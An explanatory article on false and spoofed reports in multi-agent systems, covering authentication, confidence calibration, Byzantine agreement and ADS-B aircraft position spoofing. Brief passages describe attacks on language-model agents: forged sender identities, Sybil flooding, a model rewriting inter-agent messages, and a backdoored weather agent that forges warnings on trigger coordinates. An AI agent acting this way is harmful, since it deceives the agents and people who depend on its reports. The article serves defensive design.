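# Spoofed sender reports in multi-agent systems, and what sender identity and confidence fields do about them

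## How false reports enter a network, and what the two fields tell a receiver

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that share a task or a space and exchange messages about it. Aircraft broadcast their positions, cars warn of hard braking ahead, robots pass on sensor readings, and programs built on language models hand each other answers and finished work. A report is a message claiming that something is true, and an agent is any member of the group that sends reports and acts on those it receives. The receiver needs the report because it usually cannot check the claim directly, which is also why a false report can do harm.

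Two fields in a message help a receiver decide how much to rely on it. The sender field names the agent that sent it, and the confidence field gives a number or grade for how likely or accurate the content is supposed to be. An attacker can forge either field. Spoofing, or sending a report under a false name, is the simplest way to get a false report accepted, but there are many others.

### A fire panel and its sensors

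Take an alarm panel that covers one corridor with five heat sensors. A message to the panel looks like this:

```
from:        sensor 3
time:        14:02:10
report:      no fire in corridor B
confidence:  90%
```

The sender fills in every field of a message, so any device on the same network can identify itself as "sensor 3". *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard for signed requests from automated agents, calls a sender's address that the receiver has not yet checked "a claim rather than an identity". The confidence field is also a claim unless something other than the sender supplies it. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026), for example, a separate controller scores each language-model agent's message and attaches the score as a label.

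Suppose the prior chance of a fire is 1%, and each sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fire. A "fire" report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, meaning it is 9 times as probable if there is a fire as if there is none. A "no fire" report is 9 times as probable if there is no fire. If the sensors err independently, the panel can start from the prior odds of a fire, multiply by 9 for every "fire" report and divide by 9 for every "no fire" report.

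There is no fire. Four working sensors have reported this, and the fifth has not yet reported. The prior odds of fire are 1 to 99, and each of the four reports divides them by 9. The odds are now 1 to 649,539 (99 × 9⁴), a chance of about 0.00015%. An attacker who wants the building evacuated has to overcome those odds.

### Five sources of false reports

An outsider can use the name of a real agent. If the panel keeps only the latest message under each name, a forged "fire" from "sensor 3" replaces the true report. The odds of fire are then multiplied by 9 instead of divided by 9, so the swap raises them by a factor of 81. Four such swaps bring the odds to 6,561 to 99, a 98.5% chance of fire. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as agent spoofing and traces it to protocols without strong authentication.

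An attacker can also produce the same 98.5% by altering reports in transit. The sensors send "no fire", and a relay the attacker controls changes the report before it reaches the panel. The attacker can also leave the content unchanged and alter the information about who sent it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), which covers a family of language-model agents, lists the sender's identity and role label among the fields open to manipulation. Kong and colleagues also describe an attack in which a language model intercepts messages between agents and rewrites them to fit the context, so the altered text may not look out of place.

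One attacker can also pose as many senders, which is known as a Sybil attack. Here the attacker leaves the four honest reports alone and invents sensors 6 to 12, each reporting "fire" at 90%. The odds become

(1/99) × 9⁷ / 9⁴ = 9³/99 = 729/99 ≈ 7.4 to 1,

or a chance of about 88%. Six invented sensors would have left it at 45%. The panel has done its arithmetic correctly on all eleven reports; its mistake was to treat seven messages from one attacker as seven independent observations. Kong and colleagues note that two protocols built around a central server, ACP-IBM and ACP-AGNTCY, do not spell out who qualifies to register an agent, which leaves room for this kind of flooding.

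A compromised insider has valid credentials, but an attacker controls or has misled it. Kong and colleagues give the example of a weather agent with a hidden backdoor. When certain coordinates come up, it forges a heavy-rain warning, and a logistics agent cancels flights in response. The attacker only needs to break into a weaker system that the logistics company relies on. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives a purer example, in which each hostile robot has one fixed identity and cannot create others. It reports a false location to the central planner under its real name, then ignores the jobs the planner assigns it.

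The last source of false reports involves no attacker. An honest sensor with a stuck contact sends "fire" because its circuit is closed. If that happens to one of the four, the odds of fire are 1 to 8,019, so the probability is still only about 0.012%. Even working sensors are sometimes wrong. The chance that all four are right at once is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so at least one is wrong in about a third of all checks. In *MITRA*, a general model of trust between agents, Staab and Muller (2010) say that an agent's own observations go wrong only through faulty sensors, while reports from others can also go wrong because the sender is dishonest or incompetent. They add an intermediate case, a report that is true but leaves out enough to mislead.

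One of these sources can lead to another. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* notes that a false message may spread through shared channels, summaries and stored memory. Once an honest agent accepts a forged report and repeats it, the next receiver gets the false claim under the honest agent's real name.

### What authentication checks

Authentication is a check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. One way to do it is a message authentication code, a short value that sender and receiver can both compute because they share a secret key. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), from the US standards institute, defines a widely applicable version:

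HMAC(K, text) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ text)).

H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a value of fixed length. K₀ is the key, adjusted to a standard length. The sensor combines K₀ bit by bit with a fixed pattern (ipad), puts the result in front of the message and hashes the two together. It then combines K₀ with a second pattern (opad), puts that result in front of the first hash and hashes again. The panel repeats the computation on the message it received and compares the two codes. A relay that changes "no fire" to "fire" cannot produce the matching code without the key. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists the other two approved general-purpose codes, KMAC and CMAC, which serve the same purpose.

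A match shows only that the sender belongs to the group that shares the key. If all five sensors share one key with the panel, an attacker who captures sensor 5 can send valid messages as sensors 1 to 4, and the 98.5% attack works again. A separate key for each sensor prevents this, but a smaller weakness remains. The panel holds every key, so an attacker who breaks into it can forge messages from any sensor to any other device that accepts those keys.

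Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The sensor hashes its message and transforms the hash with a private key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result but cannot make a new signature. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, lists the properties a signature should have: others can verify it, it fails if the data changes, it identifies one signer, and only that signer can create it. The panel can therefore pass a signed report to the fire brigade's computer, which can check the origin without trusting the panel.

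The receiver still needs a way to confirm that the public key belongs to "sensor 3". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual choices for software agents: tokens signed by a trusted identity provider, certificates from an organisation's own authority, or decentralised identifiers when the parties share no authority.

The check also protects only the parts of a report that the signature covers. Suppose sensor 3 signs its name, the time and the words "no fire", but not the confidence line. A relay can then change 90% to 50% and the signature will still pass. The report no longer counts as evidence either way, because a 50% report has a likelihood ratio of 1. RFC Editor's *HTTP Message Signatures*, the internet standard for signing web requests, discusses this problem under insufficient coverage and advises receivers to trust only the signed components. The standard does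 not cover a message's body by default. To protect the body, the sender has to add a digest of it and sign the digest. The receiver then has to compare the digest with the body that arrived, or it will accept a substituted body even after checking the signature.

A perfectly good signature can also be old. During a fire drill last spring, sensor 3 sent a genuine, signed "fire". An attacker who recorded it can send it again tonight, and every check described so far will pass. Shirey notes that data whose origin a receiver has verified "may have originated at any time in the past". There are two common remedies for such a replay:

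- The sender signs a timestamp, and the receiver rejects anything too old. Both clocks have to agree, and a replay within the permitted window still gets through.
- The sender signs a one-time number, or nonce, and the receiver rejects any number it has seen before. The receiver has to remember past numbers for as long as the messages remain valid. It can also choose a fresh number itself and ask the sender to sign that, which a recording cannot do.

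The right length for the window depends on the use. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures on automated web requests expire within 24 hours. That would be useless for a fire panel, since yesterday evening's "no fire" report could still be accepted during a fire this afternoon. A window of a few seconds would be more suitable.

Authentication with replay protection thus stops outsiders who use another sender's name and relays that alter a message, provided the keys stay secret and the receiver rejects messages that fail the check. It stops invented names only if someone controls who gets a key. The panel can drop sensors 6 to 12 because nobody enrolled them, but if any device can enrol itself, all seven will have valid keys and the estimate stays at 88%. Authentication does not stop a compromised insider or a faulty sensor, since both sign their reports with the right key. Shirey's glossary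 separates three properties. Data integrity means that the values have not changed, source integrity means that their source is trustworthy, and correctness integrity means that the information is accurate. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody changed the values after signing, but it is no evidence that the corridor is on fire.

The sender identity field lets a receiver count each sender only once. Suppose a panel accepts reports only from its five enrolled sensors and counts each sensor once. An attacker captures sensor 5 and sends "fire" at 90% confidence, while the other four report "no fire". The odds of a fire are then 9 to 649,539, or 1 to 72,171, which is a probability of about 0.0014%. Sending the false message a thousand times does not raise this estimate.

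### Calibration, and whose confidence it is

So far every report has carried the same weight, but sensors have good and bad readings. A confidence field lets the receiver tell them apart if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90% of all reports marked 90% are right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the report is correct. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two sides of this equation. The Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², also rewards a sender for separating its easy cases from its hard ones.

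That second quality matters because a calibrated number can be useless. Lin and colleagues describe a predictor that always states the overall success rate. In the corridor, a broken sensor would do this by sending "no fire, 99%" at every check. If there is a fire in 1% of checks, the sensor is right 99% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but it sends the same message whether or not the corridor is burning, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A panel that converted the stated 99% into a ratio of 99 would wrongly treat the message as strong evidence that there is no fire.

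A working sensor's "90%" can also mislead the panel. Over 10,000 checks with 100 fires, the sensor sends 90 true "fire" reports and 990 false ones. It is right in 90% of all its reports, as stated, but only 90 of its 1,080 "fire" reports, about 8%, are true. The panel should therefore treat "90%" as the sensor's accuracy, measured separately with and without a fire, not as the chance that the corridor is on fire.

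The evidence on language models' calibration is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompting. The study also found that tuning on human feedback could make the models' stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

Confidence in a report also differs from confidence in its sender. A sensor with a spotless record may mark a poor reading 55%, while an unknown device may mark its first message 99%. Staab and Muller separate the two by attaching a measure of uncertainty to each piece of information and having the receiver filter incoming reports by how much it trusts their source. The two are easy to confuse when both are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. A hostile sender can set its confidence field to any value.

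If the panel accepts whatever confidence the captured sensor 5 states, a stated confidence of c gives a likelihood ratio of c / (1 − c). After the four honest sensors report and before sensor 5 does, the odds are still 1 to 649,539.

| Confidence stated by sensor 5 | Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds of fire | Estimated chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 to 72,171 | 0.0014% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 to 6,561 | 0.015% |
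| 99.99% | 9,999 | 1 to 65 | 1.5% |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 1.54 to 1 | 61% |

One authenticated sender, counted once, has outweighed four honest ones by adding a few nines to its stated confidence. A report at 99.9999% carries a hundred times the weight of one at 99.99%, though the two figures look much alike to a human reader. Ordinary calibration scores are a poor guard against this. A false report at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum behind the Brier score, and one at 99.9999% adds almost exactly 1, so a single disastrous claim barely changes the score of a sender with a long and otherwise decent record.

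The remedy is to cap stated confidence at the accuracy the sensor has shown in tests. If sensor 5 tested at 90%, the panel treats any higher figure as 90%, so the ratio cannot exceed 9 and the estimate stays at 0.0014% however high a figure the attacker states. An honest sensor can still state a lower figure when its reading is poor. The panel should also reject figures below 50%. Otherwise, by the same formula, a report of "fire" at 0.0001% would count as overwhelming evidence that there is no fire, and an attacker could use it to hide a real one.

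The cap depends on authentication because the panel looks up the test result under the sender's name. Without a check on that name, an attacker would use the name of the best sensor in the building. The cap also prevents a sensor with an exceptionally clear reading from conveying how clear it is. The panel could instead test each confidence level separately and accept 99% from a sensor whose 99% reports have proved reliable. But supporting a figure of 99.9999% at the usual statistical standard would take about three million reports without an error, and an attacker who later captured the sensor would inherit its record.

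Doubt about the sender sets a limit of its own. Let q be the chance that an attacker controls sensor 5, and assume that a captured sensor always sends "fire". The likelihood ratio of its "fire" report becomes

(q + (1 − q)c) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)),

which can never exceed 1/q. With q at just 1%, a claim of 99.9999% has a ratio of about 100 instead of a million, and the estimate falls from 61% to 0.015%. The hard part is choosing q, since a sensor's past accuracy gives little indication of whether someone will capture it tomorrow.

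With the cap in place, the attacker has to capture more sensors. Against four honest ones it would take seven, as many as the invented names, but each must now be a real, enrolled device. That figure assumes that the four honest reports are independent. Staab and Muller warn against counting overlapping evidence twice, and Lin and colleagues make the same point about language-model agents, which may share training histories, so their agreement can reflect a shared error. If the four honest sensors run the same firmware and always err together, their reports count as one, and the odds of fire before sensor 5 reports are 1 to 891. A captured sensor capped at 90% would then raise the estimate back to the original 1%, while an uncapped claim of 99.99% would raise it to 92%.

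## The Byzantine generals problem: what signatures make possible

Suppose two fire panels, instead of one, now act on the same sensor's reports, one closing the fire doors and the other stopping the lifts. A captured sensor can send "fire" to one panel and "no fire" to the other, both under its real name and with valid signatures, so neither panel can detect anything wrong. An agent that may do this, or anything else, is called Byzantine, after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

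The three computer scientists had already solved the problem in more technical terms. Lamport later explained that he turned it into a story to attract attention. He said the generals were originally Albanian, until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

### The two conditions

Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors, who may do anything they like. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

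- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

If the commander is a traitor, there is no correct order, and the loyal lieutenants only have to follow the same one. The same procedure works when every general has an observation to share. Each takes a turn as commander and sends out their observation, so all loyal generals end up with the same list and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

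Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a general can tell when an expected message has not come. Under these assumptions, nobody can spoof a sender, so the sender field is always right. The problem is still unsolvable for three generals if one is a traitor.

### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander told me to retreat." Lieutenant 1 must attack anyway, because the second condition requires loyal lieutenants to obey a loyal commander.

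In another case, the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 about the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has now received the same messages as before, so must again attack. But Lieutenant 2 has received "retreat" from the commander and a claim of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. As far as Lieutenant 2 can tell, the commander could be loyal and Lieutenant 1 could be lying, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants act differently, which breaks the first condition.

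Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to the proof by Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. It concerns three processors, A, B and C, and the rules F_A and F_B by which A and B decide what C's value is. The proof constructs three complete histories of messages:

- In α, B is faulty and C honestly holds the value v.
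- In β, A is faulty and C honestly holds a different value, v′.
- In σ, C is faulty. A receives the same messages as in α, and B receives the same messages as in β.

A cannot tell σ from α, and B cannot tell σ from β. In σ both are honest, so they have to agree. That gives

v = F_A(α) = F_A(σ) = F_B(σ) = F_B(β) = v′,

which contradicts the choice of two different values. The histories include messages about messages to any depth, so further rounds of questioning do not help.

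The result extends to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a method for coping with two traitors. Three generals could then use it, each playing the part of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. In general, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

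Four generals can agree on a plan even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it, Lieutenants 1 and 2 still have two "attack" values each, so they attack. If a traitorous commander sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", the three loyal lieutenants end up with those same three values and all attack. To handle more traitors, the lieutenants relay messages over more rounds.

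Lamport and colleagues show that 3m + 1 generals are still necessary even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, rather than at the same time.

### What changes when the commander signs

Lieutenant 1 had difficulty because Lieutenant 2 could only describe the commander's order. Signatures let Lieutenant 2 pass on the order itself. Lamport and colleagues therefore also assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors may still forge each other's signatures.

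Three generals can now cope with a traitorous commander:

1. The commander signs "attack" and sends it to Lieutenant 1, then signs "retreat" and sends it to Lieutenant 2.
2. Each lieutenant sends the other a copy of the signed order.
3. Both lieutenants now hold the same set, {attack, retreat}. A loyal commander would have signed only one order, so both know that the commander is a traitor.
4. Both apply a rule fixed in advance, for example "if the set contains exactly one order, obey it; otherwise retreat." Both retreat.

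If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a "retreat" order signed by the commander. The worst Lieutenant 2 can do is send nothing, which leaves Lieutenant 1 with only the "attack" order. Lieutenant 1 can now distinguish the two situations that looked identical without signatures.

The two fire panels can do the same by forwarding the sensor's signed reports to each other. A message authentication code generally would not work here, because either the panel forwarding the report could have forged the code or the panel receiving it could not check it.

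Signatures also help when some generals can reach each other only through intermediaries. Without signatures, a receiver has to compare copies of an order that came by different routes, and needs more than 2m independent routes to be sure that honest copies outnumber altered ones. With signatures, one route free of traitors is enough to deliver the order intact, so more than m independent routes are enough. Vaidya and Tseng (2026) list both figures in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* and extend the signed case to networks with one-way links.

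Replay is still a danger if the generals run the procedure repeatedly, so Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each value. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that without such labels, no signed protocol can tolerate a third or more traitors when even two runs share the same keys and overlap in time.

### Late orders and the cost in rounds

A traitorous commander can also split the lieutenants by sending an order late. Suppose the three generals allow two rounds, one for the commander's order and one for exchanging copies. The commander sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone at the end of the second. Lieutenant 1 attacks but has no time to pass the order on, so Lieutenant 2 receives no order and retreats by default.

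The remedy is to require more signatures on later messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, explains the version that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. A message that arrives in round k must carry k signatures from different generals, starting with the commander's. The late "attack" has only one signature, so Lieutenant 1 rejects it. With m traitors, the procedure runs for m + 1 rounds. Any order accepted in the last round carries m + 1 signatures, so at least one is from a loyal general, who has already sent the order to everyone else.

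According to the blog, Lamport and colleagues do not explicitly state this rule where they describe their signed algorithm, but their later discussion of real computers gives a deadline. If a message takes at most μ to prepare and deliver, and the clocks of honest processors differ by at most τ, a processor waits until k(μ + τ) after the start for a message with k signatures. With μ at 50 milliseconds, τ at 10 milliseconds and three traitors, the last message has four signatures and is due after 4 × 60 = 240 milliseconds.

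The number of messages can grow much faster than the number of rounds. Lamport and colleagues calculate that n generals, m of them traitors, send at most (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) messages, or 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. In Dolev and Strong's version, each general passes on at most two different orders, since two are enough to show that the commander is a traitor.

No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than m + 1 rounds, but randomised methods can finish sooner on average. The protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* take an expected 10 rounds if the attacker must choose its victims in advance, and 16 if it can choose them as the protocol runs. These figures don't grow with the size of the group. The protocols work only if traitors are a minority. With one or two traitors, a method that always takes m + 1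 rounds is much quicker, at two or three rounds.

These results depend on knowing when to stop waiting for messages. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, shows that without a reliable limit on delays, signatures do not reduce the number of generals required. With six generals, two of them traitors, a general cannot wait to hear from more than four, counting itself, because the traitors may stay silent. Two groups of four may share only two members, and those two could be the traitors, who sign "attack" for one group and "retreat" for the other. The loyal generals could expose them by comparing signatures, but messages between the groups may arrive after both have acted. With seven generals, each can wait for five, and any two groups of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is loyal.

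### When every general has a reading

With a single commander and reliable timing, signatures let the loyal generals cope with any number of traitors. Combining everyone's readings is harder. Suppose four sensors report on a corridor and two of them are captured. Two sign "fire" and two sign "no fire", and each sends the same report to everyone. Every signature is valid and no sensor has contradicted itself, so nothing shows which pair is honest. With five sensors and two captured, any value that three sensors report comes from at least one honest sensor. University of New Mexico lecture notes describe a method in which agents circulate all the signed inputs and take the majority, which works if fewer than half the agents are faulty.

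The table gives the number of agents needed to cope with m faulty ones, combining the bounds from Lamport and colleagues, Vaidya and Tseng, and Dwork and colleagues.

| Agreement on | Limit on delays | Unsigned messages | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander's order | Reliable | 3m + 1 | Any number |
| A value based on everyone's own readings | Reliable | 3m + 1 | 2m + 1 |
| A value based on everyone's own readings | Unreliable | 3m + 1 | 3m + 1 |

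Lamport has complained that designers often use 3m + 1 processors when 2m + 1 would do, because they think digital signatures are too expensive. Against random faults, a signature only has to be something a broken processor is unlikely to produce by accident. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) suggests multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed power of two. An intelligent attacker could forge such a signature, so a network that expects one needs proper cryptography.

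### Agreement on a false reading

In a reliable computer system, the commander is an input device, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are processors that all do the same calculation and vote on the result. The vote works only if the healthy processors start from the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting the processors to one wire does not guarantee this, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

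Something very similar happened to a Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, with no attacker involved. As NASA's *Test Stories* recounts, one of the four main computers disagreed with the other three during fuelling. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the remaining two disagreed with each other during troubleshooting. All four computers were healthy, but a cracked diode in a unit that fed them data had weakened some of the signals, and their receivers differed slightly in sensitivity. Four computers would have been enough to handle the fault if the software had dealt with it correctly. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdown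 to the same problem.

Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem only ensures that every processor uses the same value. Signatures stop the attacker from getting two different lies accepted, but the same lie sent to everyone passes every check. If the captured sensor signs "fire" for both panels when there is no fire, the panels agree and both conditions hold.

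For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several devices, such as more than one radar, together with a procedure for agreeing on their readings. Neither is enough alone. Suppose a corridor has three temperature sensors, and each panel raises the alarm if the median reading is above 60°C. Two honest sensors read 55 and 65. The third, which an attacker has captured, sends 400 to one panel and −40 to the other. The medians are 65 and 55, so only the first panel raises the alarm. If the panels first agree on a single value for the third sensor, they get the same median, which lies between 55 and 65 whatever that value is. The panels would also need to agree on the value of any confidence field, since a captured sensor could send "fire, 90%" to one panel and "fire, 50%" to the other.

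The median protects the panels only while most sensors are right. On one Airbus flight described in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, two sensors wrongly reported an angle of attack of 4.5°, above the 4.2° limit at that speed, and the automatic protection lowered the nose. The flight computer rejected the correct reading from a third sensor because it was programmed to accept two similar values.

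Sensors of the same design, maintained by the same people, can easily fail together. Flight Safety Foundation describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in November 2008, which killed all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze in flight, fixing them at 4.2° and 3.7°. The crew then tested the low-speed protections at a relatively low altitude, but they never triggered. Signing the readings would not have helped, because the faulty values came from the aircraft's own sensors.

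Shared causes can make simultaneous failures much more common, as a rough calculation shows. If each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in 1,000, at least two fail together on about 3 flights in a million. If a maintenance error also disables two sensors at once on one flight in 10,000, the rate rises to about 103 in a million, or 34 times as high.

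## Aircraft position broadcasts: stated accuracy without proof of the sender

The frozen sensors near Perpignan gave wrong readings only to the aircraft that carried them, but aircraft also share readings with everyone around them through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft works out its position from GPS satellites and broadcasts it by radio about twice a second, along with its height, speed and identity. Air traffic controllers use these reports to keep aircraft apart, and nearby pilots can see them on a traffic display. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) describes ADS-B as a cheaper successor to traditional radar. The US and Europe have required it since the early 2020s.

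The sender field is a 24-bit address that anyone can look up in aircraft registers. Nothing in the message proves that the address is genuine. The message is only 112 bits long, according to *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013), and it contains no signature or message authentication code.

### What the quality fields state

ADS-B has three fields that serve as a confidence field. The first two take values from 0 to 11, and a web guide by moonligh7er lists the distances that some of those values represent.

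| Field | What it states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| NACp (navigation accuracy category for position) | The radius of a circle around the reported position that should contain the aircraft at least 95% of the time | 10 means 10 metres; 8 means 93 metres |
| NIC (navigation integrity category) | The radius of a larger circle that the aircraft should almost never be outside without a warning | 8 means 185 metres; 7 means 370 metres |
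| SIL (source integrity level) | The chance that the aircraft is outside the NIC circle with no warning | 3 means at most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per sample |

A value of 0 means the accuracy or integrity is unknown. According to slides from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 2021), aircraft send NIC with every position, and send NACp and SIL in a separate status message about every 2.5 seconds. A receiver can ignore positions whose quality is too low for its purpose. US rules require aircraft to report a NIC of at least 7 and a NACp of at least 8.

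The fields work well when an aircraft loses GPS. When jamming drowns out the satellite signals, NIC typically drops from above 6 to 0. Felux and colleagues map jamming by comparing, for each area and hour, how many flights report a NIC below 4 and how many report one above 6.

They work much less well against false satellite signals. A GPS receiver judges integrity largely by checking whether the satellites agree with one another. With six or more in view, it can try different subsets to find and exclude a faulty one. If an attacker imitates the whole set consistently, the signals all agree and the receiver finds nothing to exclude. SIL doesn't help either, since it describes how the equipment copes with ordinary faults, not the chance that someone is transmitting fake signals.

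### An aircraft that does not exist

An attacker on the ground can also forge the ADS-B report itself, without interfering with GPS. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how a cheap software-defined radio can transmit the reports that an aircraft on a plausible route would send, making a "ghost" aircraft appear on the ground station's console. A hostile aircraft can also replace its own address with that of a trusted one.

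*Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab for Satellite, Aerospace, Avionics, Maritime, Drone* (2023) describes a laboratory where researchers used real equipment to successfully test 12 kinds of attack on ADS-B, including spoofing, false emergency signals and altered flight paths. The paper's percentages come from two other experiments, a denial-of-service attack on portable cockpit receivers and their apps and a test that fed malformed data to the apps, so they don't measure how often a ghost aircraft would fool a pilot or controller.

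The quality fields offer no protection against spoofing, because the attacker fills them in. A ghost aircraft can report a NACp of 10, a NIC of 8 and a SIL of 3, like a well-equipped airliner. Capping these values at each sender's tested accuracy, as the fire panel did, would not help, because an attacker can use any aircraft's address.

### A real aircraft in the wrong place

In May 2026, a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying the British defence secretary was flying over Estonia when its transponder began to report that it was 300 kilometres away, over a lake near St Petersburg, travelling at 11 kilometres an hour. As El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026) explains, a transmitter on the ground can overpower the weak satellite signals with imitations. Armies mostly do this to divert drones and missiles, but passing aircraft pick up the same signals. More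 than 100 passenger aircraft broadcast false positions in the area that day.

In these cases the sender is honest and its address is correct. Felux and colleagues say that most passenger aircraft have proved good at detecting false GPS signals and excluding them from their own navigation. But most aircraft take the position they broadcast from GPS alone, so the cockpit can show the right position while the transponder sends the wrong one.

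The number of affected flights depends heavily on where the fighting is. El Mostrador cites SkAI Data Services, a firm that looks for false positions in ADS-B data. In the Gulf, the firm counted 14 spoofed flights in January 2026, 99 in February and 5,381 in March, after the US and Israel went to war with Iran. In the Baltic region, the count rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. Worldwide figures usually include jamming as well as spoofing. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports about 900 affected flights a day. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) gives more than 1,500 a day for 2025, but its total of 122,000 for the first four months averages about 1,000 a day.

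Changes in detection make the trend harder to judge. In *Double the number of GPS spoofing overnight*, SkAI's tracking site, GPSwise, reports that its count of spoofed aircraft seemed to double on the night of 23 February 2025 because it had installed a better algorithm. The old algorithm worked especially poorly for Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, so better detection may explain some of the Baltic increase. Some of the increase is probably real, since Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* that regular spoofing from Kaliningrad began only around 9 November 2024.

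The best recent evidence on the quality fields comes from Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*. They searched 607 million reports from Northeast Asia, sent between December 2025 and February 2026, for positions that implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice the speed of an airliner. They then compared each suspect position with the aircraft's track just before and after it, because a receiver with a bad clock can make a normal flight look impossibly fast.

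An official notice warned of unreliable GPS around Incheon, South Korea, from 29 December to 31 January. In that period, 3,065 anomalies passed the checks. NIC met the US minimum of 7 in 99.54% of them, and NACp met the US minimum of 8 in 99.68%. A receiver that rejected only reports below these minimums would have caught about 14 anomalies by their NIC and about 10 by their NACp.

The timing of the anomalies fits interference, though Park and colleagues did not trace them to a transmitter. They found 250 clusters involving two or more aircraft while the notice was in force, and none in the four weeks before. In one area on 5 January, 6 of the 14 aircraft passing through had anomalies, which would be unlikely if each had its own fault. The method misses false positions that drift slowly from the true ones, and it doesn't show how often spoofed aircraft stop reporting a position.

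The fields can also stay low long after an aircraft leaves the area. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea in summer 2024. About 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace, apparently because some systems cannot recover without a restart.

Authentication would not have corrected the RAF aircraft's report, since the aircraft would have signed the position over the lake with its own key.

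### Checking the position independently

Some false positions are implausible enough to spot from the broadcasts alone. An airliner cannot jump 300 kilometres in a few seconds or cruise at 11 kilometres an hour. Lo and colleagues also suggest comparing the height from GPS with the height from air pressure, which false satellite signals don't affect. The gap between the two normally changes gradually, so a sudden change is suspicious. But an attacker who invents an aircraft can make all its numbers consistent.

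A stronger check, called multilateration, ignores the reported position and uses the time at which the radio signal reaches several ground stations. For two stations,

d₁ − d₂ = c(t₁ − t₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the aircraft to the stations, t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times, and c is the speed of light. Suppose an aircraft claims to be midway between two stations 100 kilometres apart. Its signal should reach both at once. If the aircraft is actually 20 kilometres from one and 80 kilometres from the other, the signal reaches the nearer station 200 microseconds earlier (60 km divided by 300,000 km per second, ignoring the aircraft's height).

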